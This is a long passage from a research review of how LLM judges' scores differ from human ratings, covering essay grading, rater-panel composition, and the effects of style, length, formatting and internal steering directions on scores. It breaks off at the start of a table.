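Several studies suggest that LLM judges penalize the misspellings, missing commas and odd phrasing in student essays more than human graders do. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared five open models with human scores on nearly 40,000 English essays from three collections. They tried two prompts, one that only named the traits to be scored and one that included the full rubric. In all thirty combinations of judge, collection and prompt, the judge's average score was lower than the human average. The smallest gap was 0.05 points on a 1–6 scale (Llama 3.1 70B), and the largest was 1.57 points on a 1–5 scale (OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B).

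Two of the collections have separate human scores for different traits, both on a scale from 1 to 5. ELLIPSE contains essays by school students who are learning English, and DREsS contains essays by learners of English as a foreign language. These are the offsets of Llama 3.1 70B, which agreed with the human scores better than the other four judges did.

| Collection | Trait | Prompt with trait names only | Prompt with full rubric |
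|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| | Syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 |
| | Vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| | Phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 |
| | Grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 |
| | Conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 |
| DREsS | Content | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| | Organisation | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| | Language | −0.50 | −0.62 |

With the short prompt, the judge scored grammar and conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) lower than the human raters did, by about a quarter of the scoring range. Its scores were close to theirs on cohesion and slightly higher on content. The full rubric made the judge stricter on most traits, and phraseology then had the largest gap by a small margin. This harshness is so consistent that five essays were usually enough to detect it on ELLIPSE.

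Kucia and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. One is that human raters forgive mistakes as long as the message is clear. The other is that the prompts left out the writers' age, level and first language, so the judges may have scored learners against an ideal native speaker.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found the same pattern with much newer judges. They gave 258 of the ELLIPSE essays to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are their vendors' cheaper, faster models. All three were harshest on grammar, scoring it 1.71, 0.76 and 1.35 points below the average of the two human ratings, respectively. They were mildest on cohesion, scoring it 0.26 to 0.35 points below that average. For grammar, Luna put 192 of the 258 essays on the lowest of the five levels, which the human raters had used once in 516 ratings.

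These judges compressed the scale as well, but so far down that the weakest essays gained nothing from it. Gemini was 0.59 levels below the human labels on the weakest group of essays and 1.09 below on the strongest. (Those two figures are somewhat inflated, because the labels round half-levels up.)

The judges had the official description of each level, so a missing rubric can't explain their harsher scores. However, they did not have the raters' training. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters had learned to read "some errors" as some errors *for a learner in grades 8 to 12*, while the judges applied the words literally. The researchers call this explanation exploratory because they formed it after looking at the errors. The two ELLIPSE studies are also not fully independent, because they use the same collection and human raters.

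There is also evidence that LLM judges weigh surface errors more heavily than people do. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) reported that LLM graders picked up spelling and grammar mistakes that human raters seemed to overlook. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two open models consistently scored essays with informal language or non-native phrasing below the human reference. Style mattered far less in mathematics, where both models gave most answers nearly full marks regardless of phrasing.

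### Does it depend on who wrote the text?

Defenders of the optimism view can reply that the harsh and generous scores come from different kinds of text. The harsh scores come mostly from student essays, which are full of visible errors, while the generous ones come mostly from polished machine text, such as the explanations of neural networks and of merchant risk, which has hardly any. If judges reward polish and penalize visible errors, both sets of findings are correct.

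The trait results support this reply, since the judges are harshest where errors are easiest to see. A study that gave both kinds of text to the same judge also supports it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) examined 270 pieces of feedback that nine teaching assistants had written for programming students and 90 that OpenAI's o1 model had written. Three of the researchers scored all 360 without knowing which were which, and o1 scored them with the same rubric. Compared with the researchers, o1 gave lower marks to the teaching assistants' feedback and higher marks to its own.

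Self-preference could explain the second half of that result just as well, because o1 was judging its own work. The first half doesn't fit the visible-errors explanation very well either, because the judge marked the assistants down mainly for not acknowledging what the student had got right and for giving weak guidance, neither of which is a language error.

*Debatable Intelligence* also offers partial support. Its researchers had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five judges scored them above the speeches by expert debaters. GPT-4.1's speeches had paragraphs and a clear structure, whereas the debaters' were transcripts of people talking. However, nobody collected human ratings of GPT-4.1's speeches, so the judges may have been generous or the speeches may have been better.

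However, LLM judges are not consistently harsh on human texts or consistently generous to machine texts. The clearest exception among human texts is in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, in which Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) graded 1,545 essays from Estonian national trial exams. Two human assessors had scored each essay out of 27. On the ninth-grade essays, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3.66 points below the human scores and Gemini 2 Flash 1.11 below. OpenAI's o4-mini had no offset, while GPT-4o scored 0.46 points above the human scores and GPT-4.1 scored 1.71 above.

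Both judges tested were lenient on the twelfth-grade essays. Gemini 2 Flash, which had been harsh on the younger students, scored them 1.73 points too high, and GPT-4.1 scored them 4.68 points too high, or 17% of the range. This may be because the assessors' average mark fell from 16.1 for the younger students to 13.9 for the older ones, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly, from about 17.8 to 18.6. The assessors' marks presumably fell because the twelfth-grade exam demands more. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be lenient lowered its offset only to 4.27 points.

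The ninth-grade prompt reminded the Estonian judges that they were reading "just a text by an Estonian 9th grader", and they scored each of the nine criteria in a separate request. Neither was true of the judges used by Kucia and colleagues. Either difference might have made the Estonian judges milder, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still scored well below the assessors with the same prompt.

LLMs have scored other human texts generously too. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) found that GPT models generally rated student essays higher than teachers did on every criterion. In the study by Liu and colleagues, all four models rated conference papers, which were also written by people, higher than the reviewers did. A defender of the rule could replace "machine text" with "polished text" to account for the research papers, but the revised rule still wouldn't explain the student essays.

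The exceptions among machine texts weaken the rule at least as much. Besides ELLIPSE, Rao and Callison-Burch tested their three judges on several collections of dialogue and chatbot answers. The table gives the average offset, in levels, for each collection with ordered rating levels.

| Texts | Number of levels | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 5 | −1.28 | −0.77 | −1.16 |
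| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 3 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 3 | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.52 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 5 | −0.48 | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Answers by ChatGPT or Reddit users (LFQA) | 3–4 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Replies based on a given fact (USR, Topical-Chat) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.16 |
| Replies in casual chat (USR, PersonaChat) | 3 | −0.27 | −0.39 | −0.33 |

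The judges scored below the human labels on six of the seven collections. For whole dialogues, the offsets were 17% to 28% of the range, about as large as those for student essays. Some of these low scores are easy to explain. The FED and USR collections date from 2020, so their chatbots were clumsy by present standards, and a three-level scale on which people mostly choose the top level leaves a judge little room to score higher. The HelpSteer2 scores are harder to explain in these ways, because that collection has five levels and consists of the kind of assistant reply that the optimism view is about. All three judges still scored it 6% to 12% of the range below the labels.

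On tasks with yes-or-no criteria, the same judges were not consistently harsher or more lenient than people. When checking chatbot replies about health, Luna had an acceptance rate 13.8 percentage points lower than the physicians', while the other two judges were within two points. On students' chemistry answers, two of the three judges were slightly lenient.

In some of these cases the judges were probably right to be harsher. LFQA includes a ChatGPT answer containing the claim that an SD card "doesn't require a power supply". Two of the three human raters called the answer entirely accurate, and the third mostly accurate. All three LLM judges rated it only partially accurate, and Gemini's explanation identified the mistake. The offset is negative there because the raters missed an error, not because the judges were too severe.

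## How the choice of human raters changes the measured bias

Three LLM judges looked harsh because they gave lower scores for the mistake about the SD card, which the human raters had missed. An offset depends on the human raters as well as the judge, so it can grow, shrink or change sign when other people rate the same texts, even if the judge's scores stay the same.

### Beginners and experts

The human raters in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* had three levels of expertise, and the more expert groups gave lower scores. The table shows each group's average and how far each LLM judge scored above or below it.

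| Raters | VAE: human average | VAE: GPT-5.1 | VAE: Claude-Opus | CNN: human average | CNN: GPT-5.1 | CNN: Claude-Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 4.17 | +0.08 | +0.43 | 4.40 | −0.13 | +0.12 |
| Intermediates | 4.11 | +0.14 | +0.49 | 4.00 | +0.27 | +0.52 |
| Experts | 3.76 | +0.49 | +0.84 | 3.75 | +0.52 | +0.77 |
| All raters | 4.01 | +0.24 | +0.59 | 4.05 | +0.22 | +0.47 |

GPT-5.1's scores were about half a point higher than the experts' for both networks, but lower than the beginners' for the CNN, so its overall offset depends on the mix of raters. A CNN panel with four beginners for every expert would have averaged 4.27, the same as GPT-5.1, and the measured bias would have been zero. A panel of experts alone would have more than doubled the measured bias.

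Claude-Opus gave higher scores than all three groups of human raters on all seven dimensions. The gap ranged from 3% to 21% of the scale.

GPT-5.1 also no longer looks strict on substance when compared with the experts alone. Its scores for faithfulness, correctness and trustworthiness were slightly below the full panel's but 0.07 to 0.34 points above the experts'.

The researchers attribute the experts' lower scores to well-founded scepticism about AI-generated explanations. Beginners rated correctness higher than experts did, by 0.66 points for the VAE and 0.73 for the CNN, which fits this explanation because beginners may not notice false statements. But the CNN gap was wider for comprehensibility (0.79), so the experts may just have been stricter raters.

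### How much nine raters can show

To measure agreement, the researchers used the intraclass correlation, or ICC. For single raters it is, in essence,

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from consistent differences between the texts. It is 1 when all raters give a text the same score and 0 when one person's score carries no information about which text is better. The ICC averaged 0.066 for the VAE and 0.060 for the CNN, so about 94% of the variation came from differences between raters or from noise.

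Careful raters can still produce a low ICC. If the explanations were all about equally good, the raters had few differences in quality to agree on. The researchers suggest another reason, that experts scored everything lower, which reduces the ICC even when everyone prefers the same explanations. They also note that two raters' scores for a VAE explanation were within one point of each other 78% of the time.

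But the gaps between the expertise groups are too small to explain much of the disagreement, most of which was between individual raters, whatever their expertise. Two raters gave a VAE explanation the same score in 32% of cases, differed by one point in 46%, and differed by two or more in 22%. The average squared difference was therefore at least 0.46 × 1² + 0.22 × 2², or about 1.3. Assuming three raters in each group, differences between the groups contribute only about 0.1 of this.

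The small panel is still the bigger problem for the overall offsets, because a rater's general strictness affects all of that person's scores. If the nine raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the panel's average is s/√9. For the CNN, the gaps between the groups alone imply that s is at least 0.28. If we treat the nine as a random sample of possible raters, the 95% interval is then at least ±0.22 points.

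GPT-5.1's offset for the CNN was +0.22, so nine different raters could easily have put it at zero. Its offset of +0.24 for the VAE is a little more reliable because the same calculation gives a minimum margin of error of ±0.15, but differences between individuals within each group would widen that margin too. Claude-Opus's offsets are well outside both minimum margins.

With a much larger pool, researchers can show where a judge falls among human raters instead of comparing it with a single average. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this for hate speech, using a collection of social media comments labelled by 11,143 people. Their many-facet Rasch model has the form

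log (P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

where P_k is the probability that a rater picks response k, with higher responses meaning more hateful. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much it takes to agree with the survey question, and τ_k is the threshold for that response. The rater's own threshold is α, and a low α means a rater who readily calls comments hateful. All nine language models they tested had a lower α than the median person. This result concerns hate speech and not the quality of writing, but the method would work for essays or chatbot answers if enough people rated the same ones.

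### Two panels that disagree about which texts are good

Some panels of beginners and experts disagree about which texts are best, so subtracting a constant isn't enough to convert one group's scores into the other's. It would be enough if the groups differed only in strictness.

For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 1,600 news summaries that 16 automatic systems had produced from 100 articles. Five crowdworkers and three experts who had written about summarisation rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, following the same instructions. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. In one example, the experts gave top marks to a well-written summary that the crowdworkers rated as average. An LLM judge that also gave it top marks would match the experts but would seem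 generous compared with the crowdworkers.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared LLM judges with experts and crowdworkers separately. The largest judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, depending on the dimension, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest of six Qwen2.5 models to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed at 0.05 or below.

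The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they were not clicking at random. One crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. The average of all five had a reliability of about 0.83, so a judge that measured the same thing could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with it. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07.

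Narayanan then calculated how much of the variation in scores was linked to the system that wrote the summary. It was 18% to 34% for the experts and about 1% for the crowdworkers. Chance alone would produce about 1%, so the crowdworkers' scores are no use for choosing between the systems. The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, where chance would produce about 6%, so most of what the crowdworkers agreed on remains unexplained.

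Narayanan found that neither summary length nor a halo effect could explain the gap, and left its cause open. One possible cause is a clerical error. If someone had attached the crowd ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another, but their scores would be unrelated to the systems or to the experts' scores. Narayanan checked that the data reproduce the published figures for agreement within each panel, but such an error would not change those figures.

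The experts' agreement was also partly a result of the procedure. After the first round, they re-examined scores that were far apart and could see what the other experts had given. This raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The crowdworkers had only one round, and their agreement was 0.49, higher than the experts' 0.41 after their first round.

Even expert ratings may be a misleading standard on some dimensions. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the same summaries. They measured the judges' agreement with the experts using Krippendorff's alpha, which falls when one side scores consistently higher than the other. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 on three dimensions, but for fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5.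 The experts had given most systems more than 4.7 out of 5 for fluency, so the judges had almost no room to score higher and must mostly have scored lower.

Haldar and colleagues suggest that their rubric contributed to the judges' harsher scores, because it penalises formatting problems and the summaries are entirely in lower case. The experts' instructions also listed capitalisation errors as a fault, but the experts apparently overlooked them. If so, the judges look harsh partly because they followed the instructions more literally than the experts did.

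Expert and lay panels sometimes differ less than this. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), clinically trained experts and lay people rated emotional-support replies for soothing, reframing and endorsing. On 60 replies, the weighted kappa between the two panels' averages was 0.53 for soothing, 0.51 for reframing and 0.41 for endorsing, where 1 is perfect agreement. Here too, two LLM judges were closer to the experts than the lay raters were, with kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 against the experts' average.

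### When the correct score is known

If T is the score a text really deserves, the offset has two parts:

J − H = (J − T) − (H − T)

A positive offset can mean that the judge is too generous, that the people are too strict, or both. Most studies of text quality cannot tell these apart, because nobody knows T. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to rate people's work performance in experiments where T is at least partly known.

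In the first test, the model rated how the chief executives of S&P 500 companies had performed in 2024. On one scale, a 5 meant the best fifth of these executives and a 1 the worst fifth, so correct ratings would have averaged 3. When the model rated executives one at a time, its ratings averaged 3.57, and only 0.2% of executives received a 1, although a fifth should have. The average was too high by 14% of the scale's range, an error measured without human raters.

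Company managers tend to be similarly lenient, rarely using the lowest two of five ratings. A study that compared GPT-5-mini with such managers might find little or no bias, because their leniency would offset the model's.

In a second experiment, the model wrote 540 job applications at five set levels of quality, and a separate instance rated them from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". Applications meant to be in the bottom fifth averaged about 2.3 instead of 1, and those meant to be in the middle averaged about 3.7 instead of 3. However, the "true" quality is only the level that the prompt requested. The paper's bottom-fifth example is clumsy but readable, so the model may have written better applications than requested, as well as overrating them.

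The third experiment used an objective measure. In an earlier study, online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, and supervisors had estimated each worker's percentage of correct answers. The supervisors saw the worker's result for only ten images, along with the average for all workers, which was 42.5%. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information. Its ratings closely followed the line

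rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × (percentage correct on the ten images)

The ratings almost exactly follow the formula 42.5 + 0.525 × (percentage correct − 42.5). The model moved each estimate about halfway from the observed result towards the average, because ten images are weak evidence. The ratings were very close to the statistically best estimates and showed no leniency.

Human supervisors were also about right on average when nothing depended on their ratings. When they knew that a higher rating would raise the worker's bonus, their ratings rose by 9.7 points out of 100. The same information had no effect on GPT-5-mini. The model's offset was therefore about zero against the first group of supervisors and about −10 against the second, although the model was equally accurate in both cases. Its ratings were also closer to the workers' true results than individual supervisors' ratings were, by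 an average of 8.9 points without the bonus and 12.6 points with it.

The contrast with the chief executives suggests that a judge is less lenient when it has objective evidence. But the prompt for the typing task also included the average and spread of all workers' results, which may have reduced the leniency just as much. Estimating a percentage is also much closer to arithmetic than grading an essay is. GPT-5-mini was the only model tested.

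### What a study should report about its raters

A study should report how many people rated the texts, how they were recruited, and what they knew about the subject, so that readers can interpret the offset. It should also give each rater's average score along with the panel's, and calculate the offset's margin of error across both raters and texts. With nine raters, the most important uncertainty comes from the choice of raters, and a bootstrap over the texts alone leaves it out. That uncertainty is probably smaller for the English essays in Sunkavalli's audit, where the two trained raters barely differed on average.

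Rating conditions can also affect the measured bias, so a study should report whether raters had the same instructions as the judge, whether they could see one another's scores, and whether anyone's pay or grade depended on the result. If any of the texts have a known correct score, the study should compare both the judge's and the raters' scores with it.

Publishing individual ratings would let others check how the choice of raters changes the measured bias, but few datasets include enough detail. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to test LLM judges and found that only SummEval let readers compare two panels text by text and see whether each panel could tell the systems apart. HelpSteer2, on which Rao and Callison-Burch found all three of their judges too harsh, includes only the three ratings that agreed best out of up to five.

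## Whether fluency and clear structure raise the scores

The usual explanation for optimism bias is that LLM judges reward fluent, well-organised prose more than people do. If so, improving how a text reads without changing what it says should raise the judge's score more than it raises a human rating of the same text. Most studies have measured only the change in the judge's score, and several of them varied formatting, length or tone instead of fluency.

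### What the 2023 paper tested

Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges favour the answer shown first, longer answers, and their own answers. They did not test fluency, although *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* cites them for the claim that judges favour fluent answers.

For the position test, GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, and judges compared the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. When the verdict changed, the judge had usually picked whichever answer came first. This preference for the first answer cannot affect a judge that scores one text at a time.

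The length test is closer to the question. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 in two. The judges always called a tie between identical answers, so the padding must have made the difference. But the repetition made the answers longer without making them more fluent, and nobody asked people to choose between the two versions.

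Zheng and colleagues' test of self-preference was inconclusive. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data, and that a controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult. The effect of fluency is hard to test for the same reason, since changing an answer's fluency can also change its quality.

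### Markdown against plain prose

Later researchers have tried to change only the surface of a text. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its main title with the paper by Thakur and colleagues, compared five judges on 50 questions. Each question had one answer in plain prose and another with the same content in markdown, a simple markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both versions, and every judge saw each pair in both orders. The measure of style bias is

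b = P(judge picks markdown) − P(judge picks prose)

The preference score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. If there are no ties, a score of 0.76 means the judge picked markdown 88% of the time and prose 12%.

Soumik also measured a preference for length, using answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had expanded to nearly three times their original length on average, almost entirely with filler. The last column below uses the same kind of measure, and positive values mean a preference for the longer answer.

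| Judge | Markdown, all topics | Markdown, mathematics | Markdown, creative writing | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

Soumik found that style was the largest bias for most of the judges. Position made almost no difference (0.04 at most), which suggests that judges have become less sensitive to it since 2023.

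Markdown can make a technical answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be justified. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers, shown in random order. They picked markdown 57% of the time, while the judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time, apart from GPT-4o at 53%. This is one of the few direct comparisons of people and judges on texts with the same content, but it is very small. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what random choices would produce, and other readers might like markdown more.

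The comparison covers nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the style bias most consistently, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. A combined method added a rubric and ran every comparison in both orders, but it left Gemini at 0.74 and raised Claude to 0.73. Swapping the order alone changed the style bias by no more than 0.06. Step-by-step reasoning also turned GPT-4o's slight preference for shorter answers (−0.04) into a clear preference for longer ones (+0.26).

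These results are good evidence that many judges of that generation favored visible structure more than people do, but they don't measure how much structure adds to a score. When two answers have the same content, even a tiny preference can decide nearly every comparison, so a style bias of 0.76 might correspond to a tenth of a point on a 1–10 scale or to two points.

### Research papers in four styles

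The experiment that comes closest to testing fluency used scores instead of choices. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write four versions of each of 504 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. One version had features that linguists associate with native academic English and another had features they associate with non-native academic English, such as differences in the range of vocabulary and the variety of sentences. Of the other two, one sounded more confident and the other less. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed one version at a time and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

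All the models gave consistently better reviews to the confident versions. The difference between native and non-native style was much smaller and varied from model to model. If judges were very sensitive to fluent writing, the comparison of native and non-native style should have shown it.

However, the contrast in fluency was mild. The researchers told Claude to keep both versions grammatical and fit for publication, because mistakes would have lowered the quality of the paper. On a standard measure of vocabulary range, the native-style versions scored 63.9, the non-native ones 58.0, and the original papers 60.8. A judge whose scores don't change with a difference that small could still score clumsy or broken English very differently.

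The contrast in confidence was far larger. Hedging expressions such as "appears" and "tend to" occurred 1.5 times per thousand words in the original papers, 0.8 times in the confident versions and 13.6 times in the cautious ones. Because the cautious versions were much further from normal academic writing, part of the effect may be a penalty for heavy hedging rather than a reward for confidence. Hedging can also change what a sentence claims. In an automatic check of factual consistency, the cautious versions scored 0.895 out of 1 and the other three at least 0.963, although removing hedges and expressions of certainty before the check raised the cautious versions' score to 0.935.

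Nobody collected human reviews of the rewritten papers. Human reviewers may also react to confident wording, and if they react as strongly as LLM judges do, the wording doesn't widen the gap between LLM and human scores.

### Over-rated search passages

Search engine developers need labels for how well a passage answers a query, and they increasingly get them from LLM judges instead of people. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on passages that trained assessors had labelled from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The judges labelled 45% to 67% of the passages higher than the assessors had and only 5% to 12% lower. On average, their scores were 0.46 to 0.90 points higher than the assessors', or 15% to 30% of the range, which is among the larger gaps in this field.

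Yu and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages in the active voice, in the passive voice, as summaries and in expanded form. They kept only the rewrites that Gemini itself judged to have the same meaning. The active and passive versions received nearly identical labels. Every judge gave the summaries lower labels. Expanding a passage raised its label if the original label was low, but sometimes lowered it if the original label was high.

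The result for expanded passages is hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues chose passages by the label each judge first gave them. On a second reading, a label of 0 can only rise and a label of 3 can only fall, so ordinary variation in a judge's labels would produce some of the same pattern. Summaries received lower labels more consistently, though a summary may leave out a detail that made the passage relevant.

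In a further test, the researchers took passages that both the assessors and the judge had labelled irrelevant and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence either answered the question without using its words, mentioned the words "goldfish" and "grow" without saying anything about goldfish, or repeated the query. An answer in different words usually earned a label of 1 or 2, and very rarely a 3. Repeating the query raised some judges' labels more, and Gemma-3-4B gave most of those passages a 3. Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were less affected.

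A stray search query at the start of a passage makes it read worse, so fluency cannot explain these labels. The judges seem to have used matching words as a shortcut. These offsets are also weak evidence of how a large model would grade an essay, because the four models are small and relevance is a different quality from good writing.

### Text that the judge finds predictable

Another line of research links judges' choices to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a particular language model. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. For a text of n tokens,

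Perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens) ]

Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model. If a model gave each token in the text a probability of one quarter, for example, the perplexity would be 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. For each pair, they calculated how much more predictable one answer was to the judge than the other. They then grouped the pairs by that difference and compared how often the judge picked that answer with how often the human voters did. If predictability affected both equally, the two rates would rise together.

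In the main analysis, four of the six open judges favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern in a follow-up. When answers were equally predictable to them, most judges picked their own about as often as other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues therefore suggest that self-preference is largely a preference for predictable text, since a model's own answers tend to be predictable to it.

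Unlike most of the experiments, this study includes human votes on the same texts. But the researchers did not rewrite any answers, so predictable answers may also differ from surprising ones in length, vocabulary or subject. The main analysis used models from 2023 and left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because the researchers could not obtain perplexity values for them.

Perplexity is also only a rough measure of fluency. A fluent sentence can be surprising if it is original, and a list that repeats every point is highly predictable without being well written.

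### Tidy code with serious faults

Neat code can still crash, so software shows the difference between form and substance clearly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an LLM judge that rated code from 1 to 5 at a company where senior engineers had rated some of the same code. One program kept claiming memory in a busy loop without releasing it, which eventually causes a crash. The judge praised its conventional style and naming and gave it 4 for robustness, while the human expert gave it 1. A second program failed to close its event subscriptions, so memory slowly filled up. The judge gave it 4 overall, and the expert gave it 2.

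These gaps are three-quarters and half of the scoring range, far larger than any average surplus. Wahi picked these examples to illustrate a failure, so they do not show how often it happens. People scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in the benchmark, and a model tuned to match the engineers scored the rest.

A third case points to a different cause. A program contained passwords in plain text and silently discarded every error message. The judge again gave 4 and described the error handling as defensive. Wahi argues that this judge did notice the relevant code but misjudged what it does. Formatting might have made no difference to that mistake. A judge's written explanation is weak evidence of what produced its score, so the praise for naming in the first case does not prove that naming raised the score.

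### Directions inside the judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of surface cues inside the models. They collected 4,500 answers to benchmark questions and made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer for seven kinds of cue. Four of the cues were only a label or note added to the answer, such as "GPT-4:" in front of it or a statement that most reviewers had disliked it. For the fifth, they inserted citations or complaints about missing citations. For the last two, they rewrote the prose, making it wordier or terser for the sixth cue and more scholarly or more emotional for the seventh.

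As a language model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Xu and colleagues recorded these at the last token before the score. They then took the pairs in which a cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction, and subtracted the activation for the original answer from the activation for the altered one. From these differences, or from a boundary that separates original answers from strongly affected ones, they derived a single direction *v* for each cue. To intervene, they changed the activation *h* in one layer to

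h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. With a positive α, an unaltered answer should receive the kind of score that an altered one gets. With a negative α, an altered answer should get its original score back.

Both interventions worked on Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study. Adding the direction for "most reviewers disliked this" shifted scores by 3.43 points on the 1–10 scale, measured as the average distance between the old and new score distributions. A random direction of the same strength shifted them by 0.31 points. The direction for missing citations shifted scores by 1.62 points, compared with 0.21 for a random direction. Subtracting the directions from altered answers removed 61% of the distortion for reviewer dislike and 62% for missing citations.

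Unlike a correlation, the interventions show that these directions can cause biased scoring. The size of the shifts is less informative, because Xu and colleagues tuned α to make each shift as large as possible without spoiling the output or changing the order of the scores too much. Most of the directions have nothing to do with fluency. The closest is the direction for terse rewrites, which shifted scores by 1.46 points, compared with 0.19 for a random direction. Terse rewrites had lowered the scores, so this direction reflects a penalty for brevity rather than a reward for good prose.

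Without any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B gave the unaltered answers an average score of 5.84. Extra explanatory and linking phrases raised the average to 6.00, and scholarly wording raised it to 6.01. Terse rewrites lowered it to 5.24, and emotional ones to 5.77. Just adding a note that the answer had been "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised it to 6.61, more than either the extra phrases or the scholarly wording did.

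Xu and colleagues also asked six graduate students to compare 250 original and rewritten answers for each of the two prose cues. On a scale where 3 means equally good, every average was between 2.94 and 3.02. The students saw almost no difference in quality on average, but the published averages combine favourable and unfavourable rewrites, so small effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

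A gain of 0.17 points is about 2% of the range, whereas most positive offsets in other studies are between 5% and 15%. Llama-3.1-8B was also the judge most affected by favourable cues. For GPT-4.1, the average gain from the five favourable cues that tend to raise scores was 0.02 points. Polishing a decent answer therefore explains little of the usual offset. But the original answers came from capable chat models and were presumably already fluent, so the experiment could not show how much a badly written answer would gain.

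In several of these results, judges lowered scores for worse surface quality more than they raised them for better. Llama-3.1-8B deducted 0.60 points for terseness but added only 0.16 for extra phrases, and relevance scores fell more consistently for summaries than they rose for expanded passages. The harsh scores that judges give learners for grammar and spelling also fit this pattern. If this pattern holds generally, polished text avoids deductions that judges make elsewhere. That would explain why judges treat machine prose more favorably than student essays, but not why they score machine prose higher than humans do.

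### Form and substance in the two-judge study

The scores from *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* allow another check, because people and judges rated form and substance separately. The table below gives the average gap between each judge's scores and the human panel's for three groups of dimensions.

| Dimensions | VAE: GPT-5.1 | CNN: GPT-5.1 | VAE: Claude-Opus | CNN: Claude-Opus |
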